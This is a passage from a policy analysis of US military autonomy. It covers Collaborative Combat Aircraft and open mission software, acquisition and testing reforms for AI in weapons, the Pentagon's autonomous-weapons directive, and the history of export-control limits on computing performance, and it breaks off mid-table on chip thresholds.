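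In June 2026 the Air Force ordered aircraft from both General Atomics and Anduril and bought the mission software separately. It plans to have at least 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade, each costing no more than about a third as much as an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

Six companies can sell the U.S. Air Force mission software licences over the next six years, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing to be the main supplier for the first batch, and the Air Force plans to choose by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its crews' needs. In February the Air Force was not considering Anduril's Lattice software for this batch, so the company's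 place among the three in June is some evidence that the interface has kept the competition open.

Anduril's role also points to a weakness, because the company makes one of the aircraft and has to integrate its competitors' software into it. Anduril knows the aircraft better than they do and has little commercial reason to help them win. Government ownership of the interface reduces that advantage but can't remove it.

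Collins's program, Sidekick, controlled General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February and carried out commands from an operator on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). The programs Hivemind and Lattice flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A. These flights showed that software from three companies could direct the new drones, and that one drone could switch programs in the air.

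The flight tests did not show that a program written for one type of aircraft works equally well on the other, which is the more valuable half of the Air Force's claim. Switching programs in mid-flight also does not show how long the integration took, since engineers had presumably loaded and tested both programs beforehand. The behaviours were also basic. Shield AI's announcement, published by Joint Forces News as *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test*, mentions mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviours".

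On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Investigators traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and flights resumed on 21 May after a software fix (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*). The autopilot is part of the flight software, below the open interface. General Atomics' president told Aviation Week that the company had designed a new autopilot for this aircraft (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Software at that level has to match the weight, balance and aerodynamics of a particular vehicle, so it will probably remain tied to the manufacturer.

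Later flights came closer to combat. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October that an F-22 fighter had taken tactical control of Anduril's YFQ-44A in the air. The YFQ-44A had fired a missile in July, and the YFQ-42A fired one in a test announced on 30 November. The YFQ-42A's target was digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). Such a test can check that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and receives its data, but not whether it would hit an enemy who was manoeuvring and jamming.

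Stassis (2026) reported in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that a third design, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by early October, and that the Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. With more types of aircraft, the Air Force would save more by reusing one software program across them and have more chances to test whether this works.

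AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights at close range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step for the Pentagon's research agency. The Swedish aircraft maker Saab has already tested this in a crewed fighter. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an AI program from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E in simulated long-range combat. On the last of three flights, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire, and the pilot could take back control.

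Saab had designed the Gripen E to keep flight-critical software separate from tactical software, which made it much easier to add Centaur, a program from another company, Helsing. Their trial of Centaur is good evidence that the separation works on a crewed fighter. But the public account of the trial comes from the two companies, and three flights without live weapons cannot show how Centaur would perform in a war.

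### Is the value moving into the software?

In *Software-defined Defence* (2023), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Soare, Singh and Nouwens argue that software increasingly determines which side has the advantage. They want armed forces to design weapons around software and data from the start, separate software from hardware and sensors from weapons, and build systems that support human decisions.

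Advocates' best argument for separating the computer from the vehicle is speed. New software can add a function in weeks or months, while armed forces usually wait 12 to 16 years for a mid-life hardware upgrade. Saab updates the software on its military aircraft every two years. In electronic warfare, engineers can release new software daily or even hourly, which matters when an enemy can ruin a guided shell's accuracy within weeks by changing its jamming.

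Soare and colleagues also cite the growth in code, but that evidence is weaker. They list 1,700 lines of avionics code for the F-22 and 24,000 for the F-35, a 14-fold increase. Both figures must be in thousands. The 24 million lines usually quoted for the F-35 also include software on the ground. Lockheed Martin puts the onboard code at more than 8 million lines, so the increase in the aircraft was closer to fivefold. The F-35's delays also show that more code does not necessarily make a better fighter.

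Software can be indispensable to a weapon without being the main source of its value. Soare and colleagues quote a description of the F-16 without its flight-control code as "just a $15 million lawn dart". But the code is not a weapon by itself, and much of what the aircraft can do depends on its shape, engine and fuel.

Range is the clearest case. For a jet in steady cruise,

R = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)

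Here *V* is speed, *c* is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, *L/D* is the ratio of lift to drag, and *W₀* and *W₁* are the aircraft's weights before and after it burns its fuel. Better software can choose a more efficient altitude and speed or a shorter route, but it cannot enlarge the fuel tanks. If fuel makes up 30% of the take-off weight, a designer who wants 50% more range from the same engine and aerodynamics has to raise that share to 41%.

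Payload and top speed are also physical limits. An aircraft with two missiles can fire at most twice before it returns to base, however well it chooses its targets.

Signature, meaning how visible an aircraft is to radar and other sensors, also depends mainly on its construction. Rogoway (2026) points out in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the YFQ-42A can carry missiles in an internal bay, while the YFQ-44A has to carry them under its wings. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section. If external missiles made the cross-section ten times as large, a radar that would have detected the aircraft at 50 kilometres would detect it at about 89. An aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second would then give defenders more than two and a half minutes of extra warning. Mission software can plan a route around known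 radars, but the detour uses fuel.

The claim therefore holds best for sensing, jamming, navigation and coordination, where an opponent can change tactics quickly and the existing antennas and processors still have spare capacity. It is much weaker for a long flight to a well-defended target. Soare and colleagues themselves note that some platforms have run out of room for new sensors and displays.

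### Identical vehicles with different abilities

In February 1991 a Patriot air defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had run continuously for about 100 hours, and a small error in how its software calculated time had grown until the system searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, and it did not change how a battery looked from the outside.

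Open architecture will make such differences more common, because armed forces will change software more often and buy it from more suppliers. Photographs of an FQ-44A can help a foreign analyst estimate its range and payload, but they do not show which company's mission software it is running or how good that software is. An intelligence service may therefore be badly wrong about how the aircraft would fight, and treaty inspectors would have the same problem.

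Analysts can learn more by watching exercises and intercepting signals, but only about the software that crews use in peacetime. Armed forces already keep some radar and jamming modes secret until a war, and they could do the same with a mission program.

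## Buying, testing and approving weapons whose computers keep changing

An air force must fund, test and approve a secret mission program before it can hold the program in reserve for a war. American procedures for this developed around aircraft and missiles that changed little once production began. They now also have to cover processors that go out of date in a few years and AI models that developers replace within months.

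### From a stated need to a weapon in service

A large American weapon traditionally starts as a written requirement, a list of what the weapon must do. The table gives a rough duration for each stage, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Rough duration | What becomes hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Up to two years | The performance the weapon must reach |
| Budget | About two years | How much money the programme gets, and for what |
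| Contract | One to two years | The supplier, and often who can upgrade the weapon |
| Development | Five years or more | The processor, once engineers finish the detailed design |
| Operational testing | Months to several years | The version of the software or AI model |
| Delivery to units | Several years | Training, spare parts and maintenance |

The processor becomes hard to change once engineers settle its space, power and cooling. Developers can replace an AI model much later, but test results apply to the version tested, so a new version requires repeating at least some of the testing.

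GAO reported in 2025 that major programmes expected to take almost 12 years, on average, from their formal start to a first usable capability, or about six chip generations of two years each. Planners start work on a budget about two years before the money arrives, so they have to guess which computer they will want. If the performance per parameter of open AI models keeps doubling every three months, it will double eight times in those two years. If Congress misses its deadline and extends the old budget, the services generally can't start new programmes.

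The time individual programmes take varies widely. Steckler, whose August 2026 Carnegie study uses drones to examine what slows military AI, describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012, a year after an urgent request from the field, and the aircraft first flew in 2013. The Navy did not clear the aircraft for operations until 2019, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. The THAAD missile defence system took 16 years, or eight chip generations, to go from contract in 1992 to first fielding in 2008.

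LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that the small company SpektreWorks copied from Iran's Shahed, is at the other extreme. It went from a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to combat in less than a year. The contract came through a fast-track programme dating from 2022, so the American system could already field simple, cheap weapons quickly.

### What the reforms change

In December 2019 Congress passed a law ordering a separate route for buying software. Programmes on this route must show within a year of first spending money that their software works for real users, and must then deliver new functions at least once a year. They can skip the formal requirements process used for hardware. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this route the default for software, including software in weapons. By then more than 80 programmes were using it.

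The software route lets a fighter's mission program and its airframe follow different timetables, but an update that needs a better processor or more memory than the aircraft has must still wait for new hardware. Code may also arrive faster because AI helps to write it. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for such work. Unless testing speeds up too, faster coding will only lengthen the queue of software waiting to be tested.

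In its 2025 procurement overhaul, the Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its formal process for approving requirements. It also replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related weapons.

The second change is meant to prevent the kind of delays that Steckler describes in the Replicator programme. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade attack drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another its munition, and officials involved in Replicator blamed such hurdles for much of the shortfall. A single executive could have settled disputes between the two offices.

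Steckler also sees risks in the overhaul. One office now has to handle contracts, airworthiness and cybersecurity for a whole portfolio, after the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025. The old requirements process was slow, but companies could learn from it what the military needed. Central control doesn't guarantee speed either, as shown by the F-35 programme, which a single office has run since 2001. The Pentagon is still centralising. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems.

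The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 sets the tightest deadline. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the government now also calls the Pentagon, tells its chief AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

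Thirty days is realistic for a text assistant on an office network, where users can check a doubtful answer. For a model that guides a weapon, a test range might not even have a free slot within 30 days. The strategy does not distinguish between these uses, though its language about vendors and public releases mostly fits general-purpose models.

There are few public measurements of what the reforms have achieved. The strategy set up seven leading projects and gave them six months to hold a first demonstration. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These agreements give the Pentagon access to the models, but there seem to be no public figures on how often new models arrive within 30 days. Large weapons programmes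 begun under the new rules are too recent to show whether they will finish sooner. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the January document was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in about four years. At that rate, a programme with a 12-year schedule may have to follow several more.

### Why old test results stop counting

The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale of nine "technology readiness levels", from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that this scale suits hardware but misses the ways AI fails. A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. It can also become "un-ready" after fielding, when developers retrain it or its performance drifts.

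Suppose a target detector gets 950 of 1,000 test images right and a retrained version gets 960. All 40 of the new version's errors could be on images the old one got right. If many of those images show ambulances, the retrained detector is more dangerous despite its higher score. Testers can find this out only by running the new version on the same images and looking at the individual errors.

A new processor can change the results even if nobody retrains the model. Engineers may have to store the model's parameters as less precise numbers to suit the chip, which slightly alters the model's outputs and can change the label of a borderline object from "truck" to "tank". A faster chip may also process more camera images per second, so the tracking software receives data at an untested rate.

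The amount of testing depends on how rare failures have to be. If testers run *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a weapon chooses a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. At 20 realistic trials a day, that takes 150 days. A team that wanted to finish within 30 days of a model's release would need to run 100 trials a day, and would have to start again with the next model.

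Simulators can run thousands of trials overnight, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated weather, sensors and enemy. Browne and Bailey accept that thorough testing slows deployment, but they think the delay is worthwhile because a failure in combat could be so damaging. Their argument is stronger for a missile than for a program that sorts maintenance records.

### Proving that flight software finishes on time

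Flight software also has to meet its deadlines every time, which is harder to prove on a multicore processor because the cores share a path to memory.

Suppose an operating system gives flight control a slot of 5 milliseconds. Running alone on the chip, the program takes 4 milliseconds, of which 2.4 are spent waiting for memory. If a new mission program on another core doubles that wait, flight control takes 6.4 milliseconds and misses its deadline. The old proof of its timing no longer holds, even though the flight-control code hasn't changed.

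Civil aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have published guidance on using multicore processors in aircraft. Developers have to identify how programs on different cores can slow one another, and show that each program still meets its deadlines. If they prove that the system isolates the programs well enough, they may test each one separately. Otherwise they have to measure timing with all the final software running together, and repeat at least part of that work when one program changes. The US armed services certify the airworthiness of their own aircraft, but they often borrow civil standards.

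Some developers have avoided the problem by switching off every core but one. This makes the timing much easier to prove but leaves three-quarters of a four-core chip unused, so an aircraft may gain far less from a new processor than the processor's specifications suggest.

### A smaller test office

US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Steckler, citing a RAND study, reports that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. The armed services run most operational tests themselves. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, approves the test plans for major programmes and reports independently to Congress on the results.

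In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its office overseeing weapons testing and 80% to the office's budget. Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. The law still requires testing, and the services kept their own test units, but far fewer people now check those units' plans and conclusions. Two former directors of testing warned that the cuts risked "leaving the joint force with shiny new tools that fail when it matters most."

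The office can still report problems with the Pentagon's largest programme. In March 2026 it reported that no F-35 with the new computer was ready for combat. It has less capacity to examine the Pentagon's AI projects, which number more than 300, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and in April 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still unfinished. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, took these figures from a GAO report of 14 October. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

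GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. As NPR reports, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the monitoring answers are worrying for software that changes after deployment, because testing before fielding cannot reveal later drift.

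### When an autonomous weapon needs senior approval

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum issued on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised text by early December.

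Under the 2023 version of the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also verify that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or prompts an operator for instructions if it can't. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Steckler calls the policy "loose by design".

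Many weapons are exempt from this review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. They also cover human-supervised defensive systems that protect bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles or drones. The last exemption is for non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical impact.

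The Ukrainian modules that steer a drone into a vehicle marked by its pilot would fall under the first exemption. If a software update allowed the same drone to search for any tank of a particular model, the drone would need senior review, even with the same processor and airframe, because the directive does not treat a type of tank as a target that an operator has selected.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A faster processor alone is not on this list, but a retrained model might be. The directive gives no number for how large a change has to be. A developer who retrains a detector every month therefore has to keep checking whether the approval still applies. Each new version is compared with the one officials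 approved, so twelve small changes could together require a new review.

The threshold for retesting is much lower. After the first operational tests, the directive requires checks that any further change has not weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. An update that alters how the weapon moves from one state to another, for example from searching to attacking, may require new operational tests of the whole system. Before fielding, developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

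The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has passed laws on notification of these waivers, most recently in a provision summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The pending update has drawn objections. In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause an incident that would make the United States lose access to foreign bases. Just Security, a legal website, argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions but not an overhaul.

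The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

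### Barriers that faster buying does not remove

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: bureaucracy, testing, technical problems, culture, politics, industry, integration into units and human oversight. The study relies on interviews and Steckler's experience as an Army aviation officer, so it is better at explaining how programmes go wrong than at measuring how often they do.

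One of its best examples involves the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone that the Army already owned. In 2014 the Army began placing Shadows in the same units as Apache attack helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. Officers had little incentive to report that the pairing was failing, and a faster contract would not have changed that.

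Production is another obstacle. American weapons makers face limits on using cheap Chinese components, and they pay skilled workers about ten times as much as Ukrainian firms do. Congress can also keep old equipment in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk reconnaissance drone and spend the money on one better suited to jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked the change.

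Steckler expects a major war to remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles. But a war would not quickly supply the missing batteries and rare earth minerals, or units trained to use the new weapons. On this view, the reforms of 2025 and 2026 concentrate on some of the obstacles that a war would reduce anyway.

### Is slowness or haste the greater danger?

Hegseth's strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force likewise said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo is meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone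 guidance*).

Delay has killed soldiers. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for mine-resistant vehicles despite urgent requests, and Steckler writes that hundreds died as a result. Delay is also becoming more dangerous where an enemy can adapt through software, as Calpin warned in 2000. If Russian jammers can ruin a guided shell's accuracy in six weeks, a countermeasure that takes a year to approve will often arrive too late.

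Ukraine has gone furthest in cutting delay. Before 2022 it needed one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system, and now it can do so in as little as two weeks. Front-line units do much of the remaining testing in combat, and one soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, they simply stop using it.

This works because the drones are cheap, plentiful and mostly under a pilot's control, so a failure usually means losing one drone and one attack. Even while fighting for survival, Ukraine could not get an aircraft as complex as a fighter into effective use in two weeks. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send it F-16s, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Pilot error contributed to crashes in the meantime.

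Rushing weapons into service has also killed soldiers. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed in combat. In the Second World War, B-29 bombers entered production before their makers had finished testing them, and engine problems destroyed more of them than enemy fire did. More recently, the Switchblade drone underperformed in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. The Pentagon then bought it in bulk for its Replicator drone program.

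Military personnel may also refuse to use systems they do not trust. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because it was unclear how the system would behave in combat. This account comes from one defence official, and Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training more than of testing. Still, a 30-day deadline would have made little difference on that ship, because the captain already had the update and chose to delay it.

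Steckler recommends letting users test cheap, narrow systems in the field while keeping strict tests for platforms that carry out complex operations. Steckler also recommends more testers, including teams that try to fool a system's sensors or corrupt its training data. Testing the two kinds of system differently makes sense, but price alone is not enough to decide which ones need strict tests. A $500 drone that chooses its own targets can kill the wrong people as easily as an expensive one, and field testing may reveal the fault only after those deaths.

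## Export controls that set a limit on computing performance

The Pentagon's approval rules cover only the weapons it buys. To slow the development of foreign weapons, the United States restricts what companies can sell abroad. For computers and chips, it has usually set a performance threshold, a level of computing power above which the seller needs an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these rules and grants or refuses licences.

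The number stays the same while computers improve. If ordinary computers double in performance every *T* years, they reach a limit set at *k* times their current performance after

t = T × log₂(k)

years. With a doubling time of two years, a limit ten times above today's desktops lasts about 6.6 years, and raising it tenfold again buys only another 6.6. As products approach the limit, officials can raise the number, measure performance in another way, or restrict something else, such as the buyer or the use. American officials have done all of these since 1992.

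### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export limits through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 that could stop a member from selling listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Supercomputers were fairly easy to control at first because there were few of them and American firms made almost all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 1984 Japan was the other main producer, and the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries. In 1993 the United States relaxed its own limit without Japan's consent. Japan protested and relaxed its limit by a smaller amount.

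CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps lists of sensitive goods, but each member decides for itself what to sell. A member may sell a product that another has refused to sell to the same customer, so a strict limit in one country can move the sale to another.

Officials measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated the figure from the machine's design instead of timing a real program. They multiplied the rate of operations by 1/3 + w/96, where *w* is the length of the numbers in bits, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds.

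| Year | US limit (MTOPS) | Sales that needed a licence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries |
| 2000 | 28,000 | Buyers in the same countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers in the same countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Buyers in the same countries |

The first two limits covered more countries than the later ones, so the fairest comparison starts in 1996. That year the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to allies such as Canada and Japan needed no licence, while licences for Iran and North Korea were likely to be refused. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for other buyers.

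The limit rose 27-fold in about six years, from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling roughly every 15 months. If it had kept pace with transistor counts doubling every two years, it would have grown only eightfold, to 56,000. Clock speeds were still rising quickly at the time, and manufacturers were also putting more processors into each server.

The last increase reportedly followed one product, a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Each chip scored 6,500 MTOPS, and the server scored 190,000, exactly the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000. If the 1996 limit had stayed in force, a shop in Beijing would have needed an American licence to import many ordinary office computers.

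International control lists changed more slowly. In December 2002 the Wassenaar members agreed to raise their own limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003) added the change to American rules a year later. If computing power doubled every 15 months, computers would have become 1.7 times as powerful in that year.

### What the number left out

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments paid for a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. It concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for control because computing was improving and spreading around the world. It recommended upper and lower limits tied to important military uses. This approach is sensible because a limit can work only if it lies above what a buyer can get elsewhere and below what an important military task requires, so no limit can prevent a task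 that ordinary computers can already handle.

By 2000, ordinary computers were powerful enough for many military tasks. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of what mass-produced Pentium processors later offered. Physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes far more computing power and also requires data from real tests, which few countries have. A country that has the data can use a faster computer to replace some tests and help hide its progress, so the export limits still had some value.

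A buyer could also get around the limit by clustering, or linking many small computers to work on one problem. Each machine was legal to export, and 16 to 32 desktops of 2004 had a combined theoretical performance of 190,000 MTOPS, although a cluster loses time passing data between machines and suits some calculations better than others. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were already using this method.

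GAO criticised both the measure and the way officials changed it. In a December 2000 report it objected that MTOPS depended on the processor's clock rate and ignored memory speed and the connections between processors. It had also examined the reports in which the president had to justify each increase to Congress. As McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise its findings, the administration had mainly looked at what was already for sale, and had not said which national security interests it was protecting at each level or which military uses it wanted to prevent. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", the terms on which officials based their decisions.

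The criticism was fair, but officials had few better options. GAO considered counting processors instead, but found no agreement on what counted as one processor. Restricting the equipment that links computers into clusters would also have been hard, because other countries sold most of it cheaply. Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure everyone understood was better than none.

American computer makers wanted the limits raised or abolished. They argued that foreign competitors would take the lost sales and spend the profits on research, which would eventually weaken American technology and the armed forces that relied on it. In 2004 the United States sold China $780 million of computers and components, about 3% of such exports. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to only $35 million that year, but by then the limit was so high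 that few sales needed a licence. These figures are therefore a poor guide to what a strict limit would have cost.

Enforcement of the controls was also weak. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, and the machine went back to the United States that November.

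Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice of smaller sales to the third tier and ordering officials to check where the computers ended up. By January 2002 about 700 of these inspections were overdue, some for computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence. The same law made the president wait six months before a higher notification level took effect. In that time, computing performance would grow another 32% if it doubled every 15 months.

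### Changing the unit of measurement

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States adopted the new measure in 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = Σ (wᵢ × Rᵢ)

*Rᵢ* is the peak rate of each processor in trillions of operations per second. The weight *wᵢ* is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. These weights make true supercomputers count more heavily, so a mass-market machine is less likely to exceed the limit.

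Regulators still had to raise the limit after adopting the new unit. The American limit rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 by 2022, doubling roughly every two and a half years. This slower pace matches the slower improvement of chips after Dennard scaling ended. One of the revisions came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. The measure is still in use, and in April 2026 AMD (2026) published APP figures for its server processors to help customers comply.

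APP captures almost none of the work that AI chips do best. Neural networks mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the formula excludes operations on them. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, can perform 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it an APP of about 6 at the lower weight. Even a server with eight of them scores only 47. To restrict AI chips, officials needed a measure that included operations on shorter numbers.

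### The line at 4,800

They introduced one in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the new limits by pointing to China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology towards the armed forces. The first version multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. In 2023 BIS renamed this measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more precisely, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The formula is

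TPP = 2 × M × b

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length. Chip makers usually count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is simply the published speed times the bit length. The exporter calculates it for every bit length that the chip supports and uses the highest result. Speeds that depend on sparsity, or skipping multiplications by zero, do not count.

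Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a manufacturer can't change the result by advertising operations of a different length. According to Nvidia's specifications, an A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Both give a TPP of 4,992. The limit is 4,800, 4% lower, so officials seem to have set it to cover this chip.

The 2022 rule's performance limit applied only to chips that also had a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia legally designed versions of its chips with slower connections for China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that they trained AI models almost as well as the restricted chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the test. CSET explains that BIS dropped the connection speed requirement and added two new criteria.

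The controls also consider a chip's performance density, which is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its logic in square millimetres, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Performance density distinguishes modern chips from large old ones. A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04, just above the threshold. Some weaker data-centre chips need only an expedited licence for China, which the exporter must apply for at least 25 days before shipment.

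These rules do not apply to chips for games, cars or robots with a TPP below 4,800. Above that threshold, the seller needs an expedited licence for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, but no licence elsewhere. BIS kept these lighter rules to avoid restricting ordinary consumer products. But Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,285, exceeded the threshold, and the company then sold a version in China with roughly a tenth fewer processor cores.

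The US government had also changed its aim. In the 1990s officials raised the limit as computers improved, so that rivals stayed a few years behind. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit serves that aim because the gap between 4,800 and the best American chips widens every year. But the limit also gradually covers cheaper and more ordinary products.

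### A robot's computer at 86% of the limit

The Jetson modules that guide many drones are getting close to the limit. Nvidia's advertised speeds for them assume sparsity, so the table lists half those speeds. The A100 and H200 figures are Nvidia's speeds without sparsity.

| Computer | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
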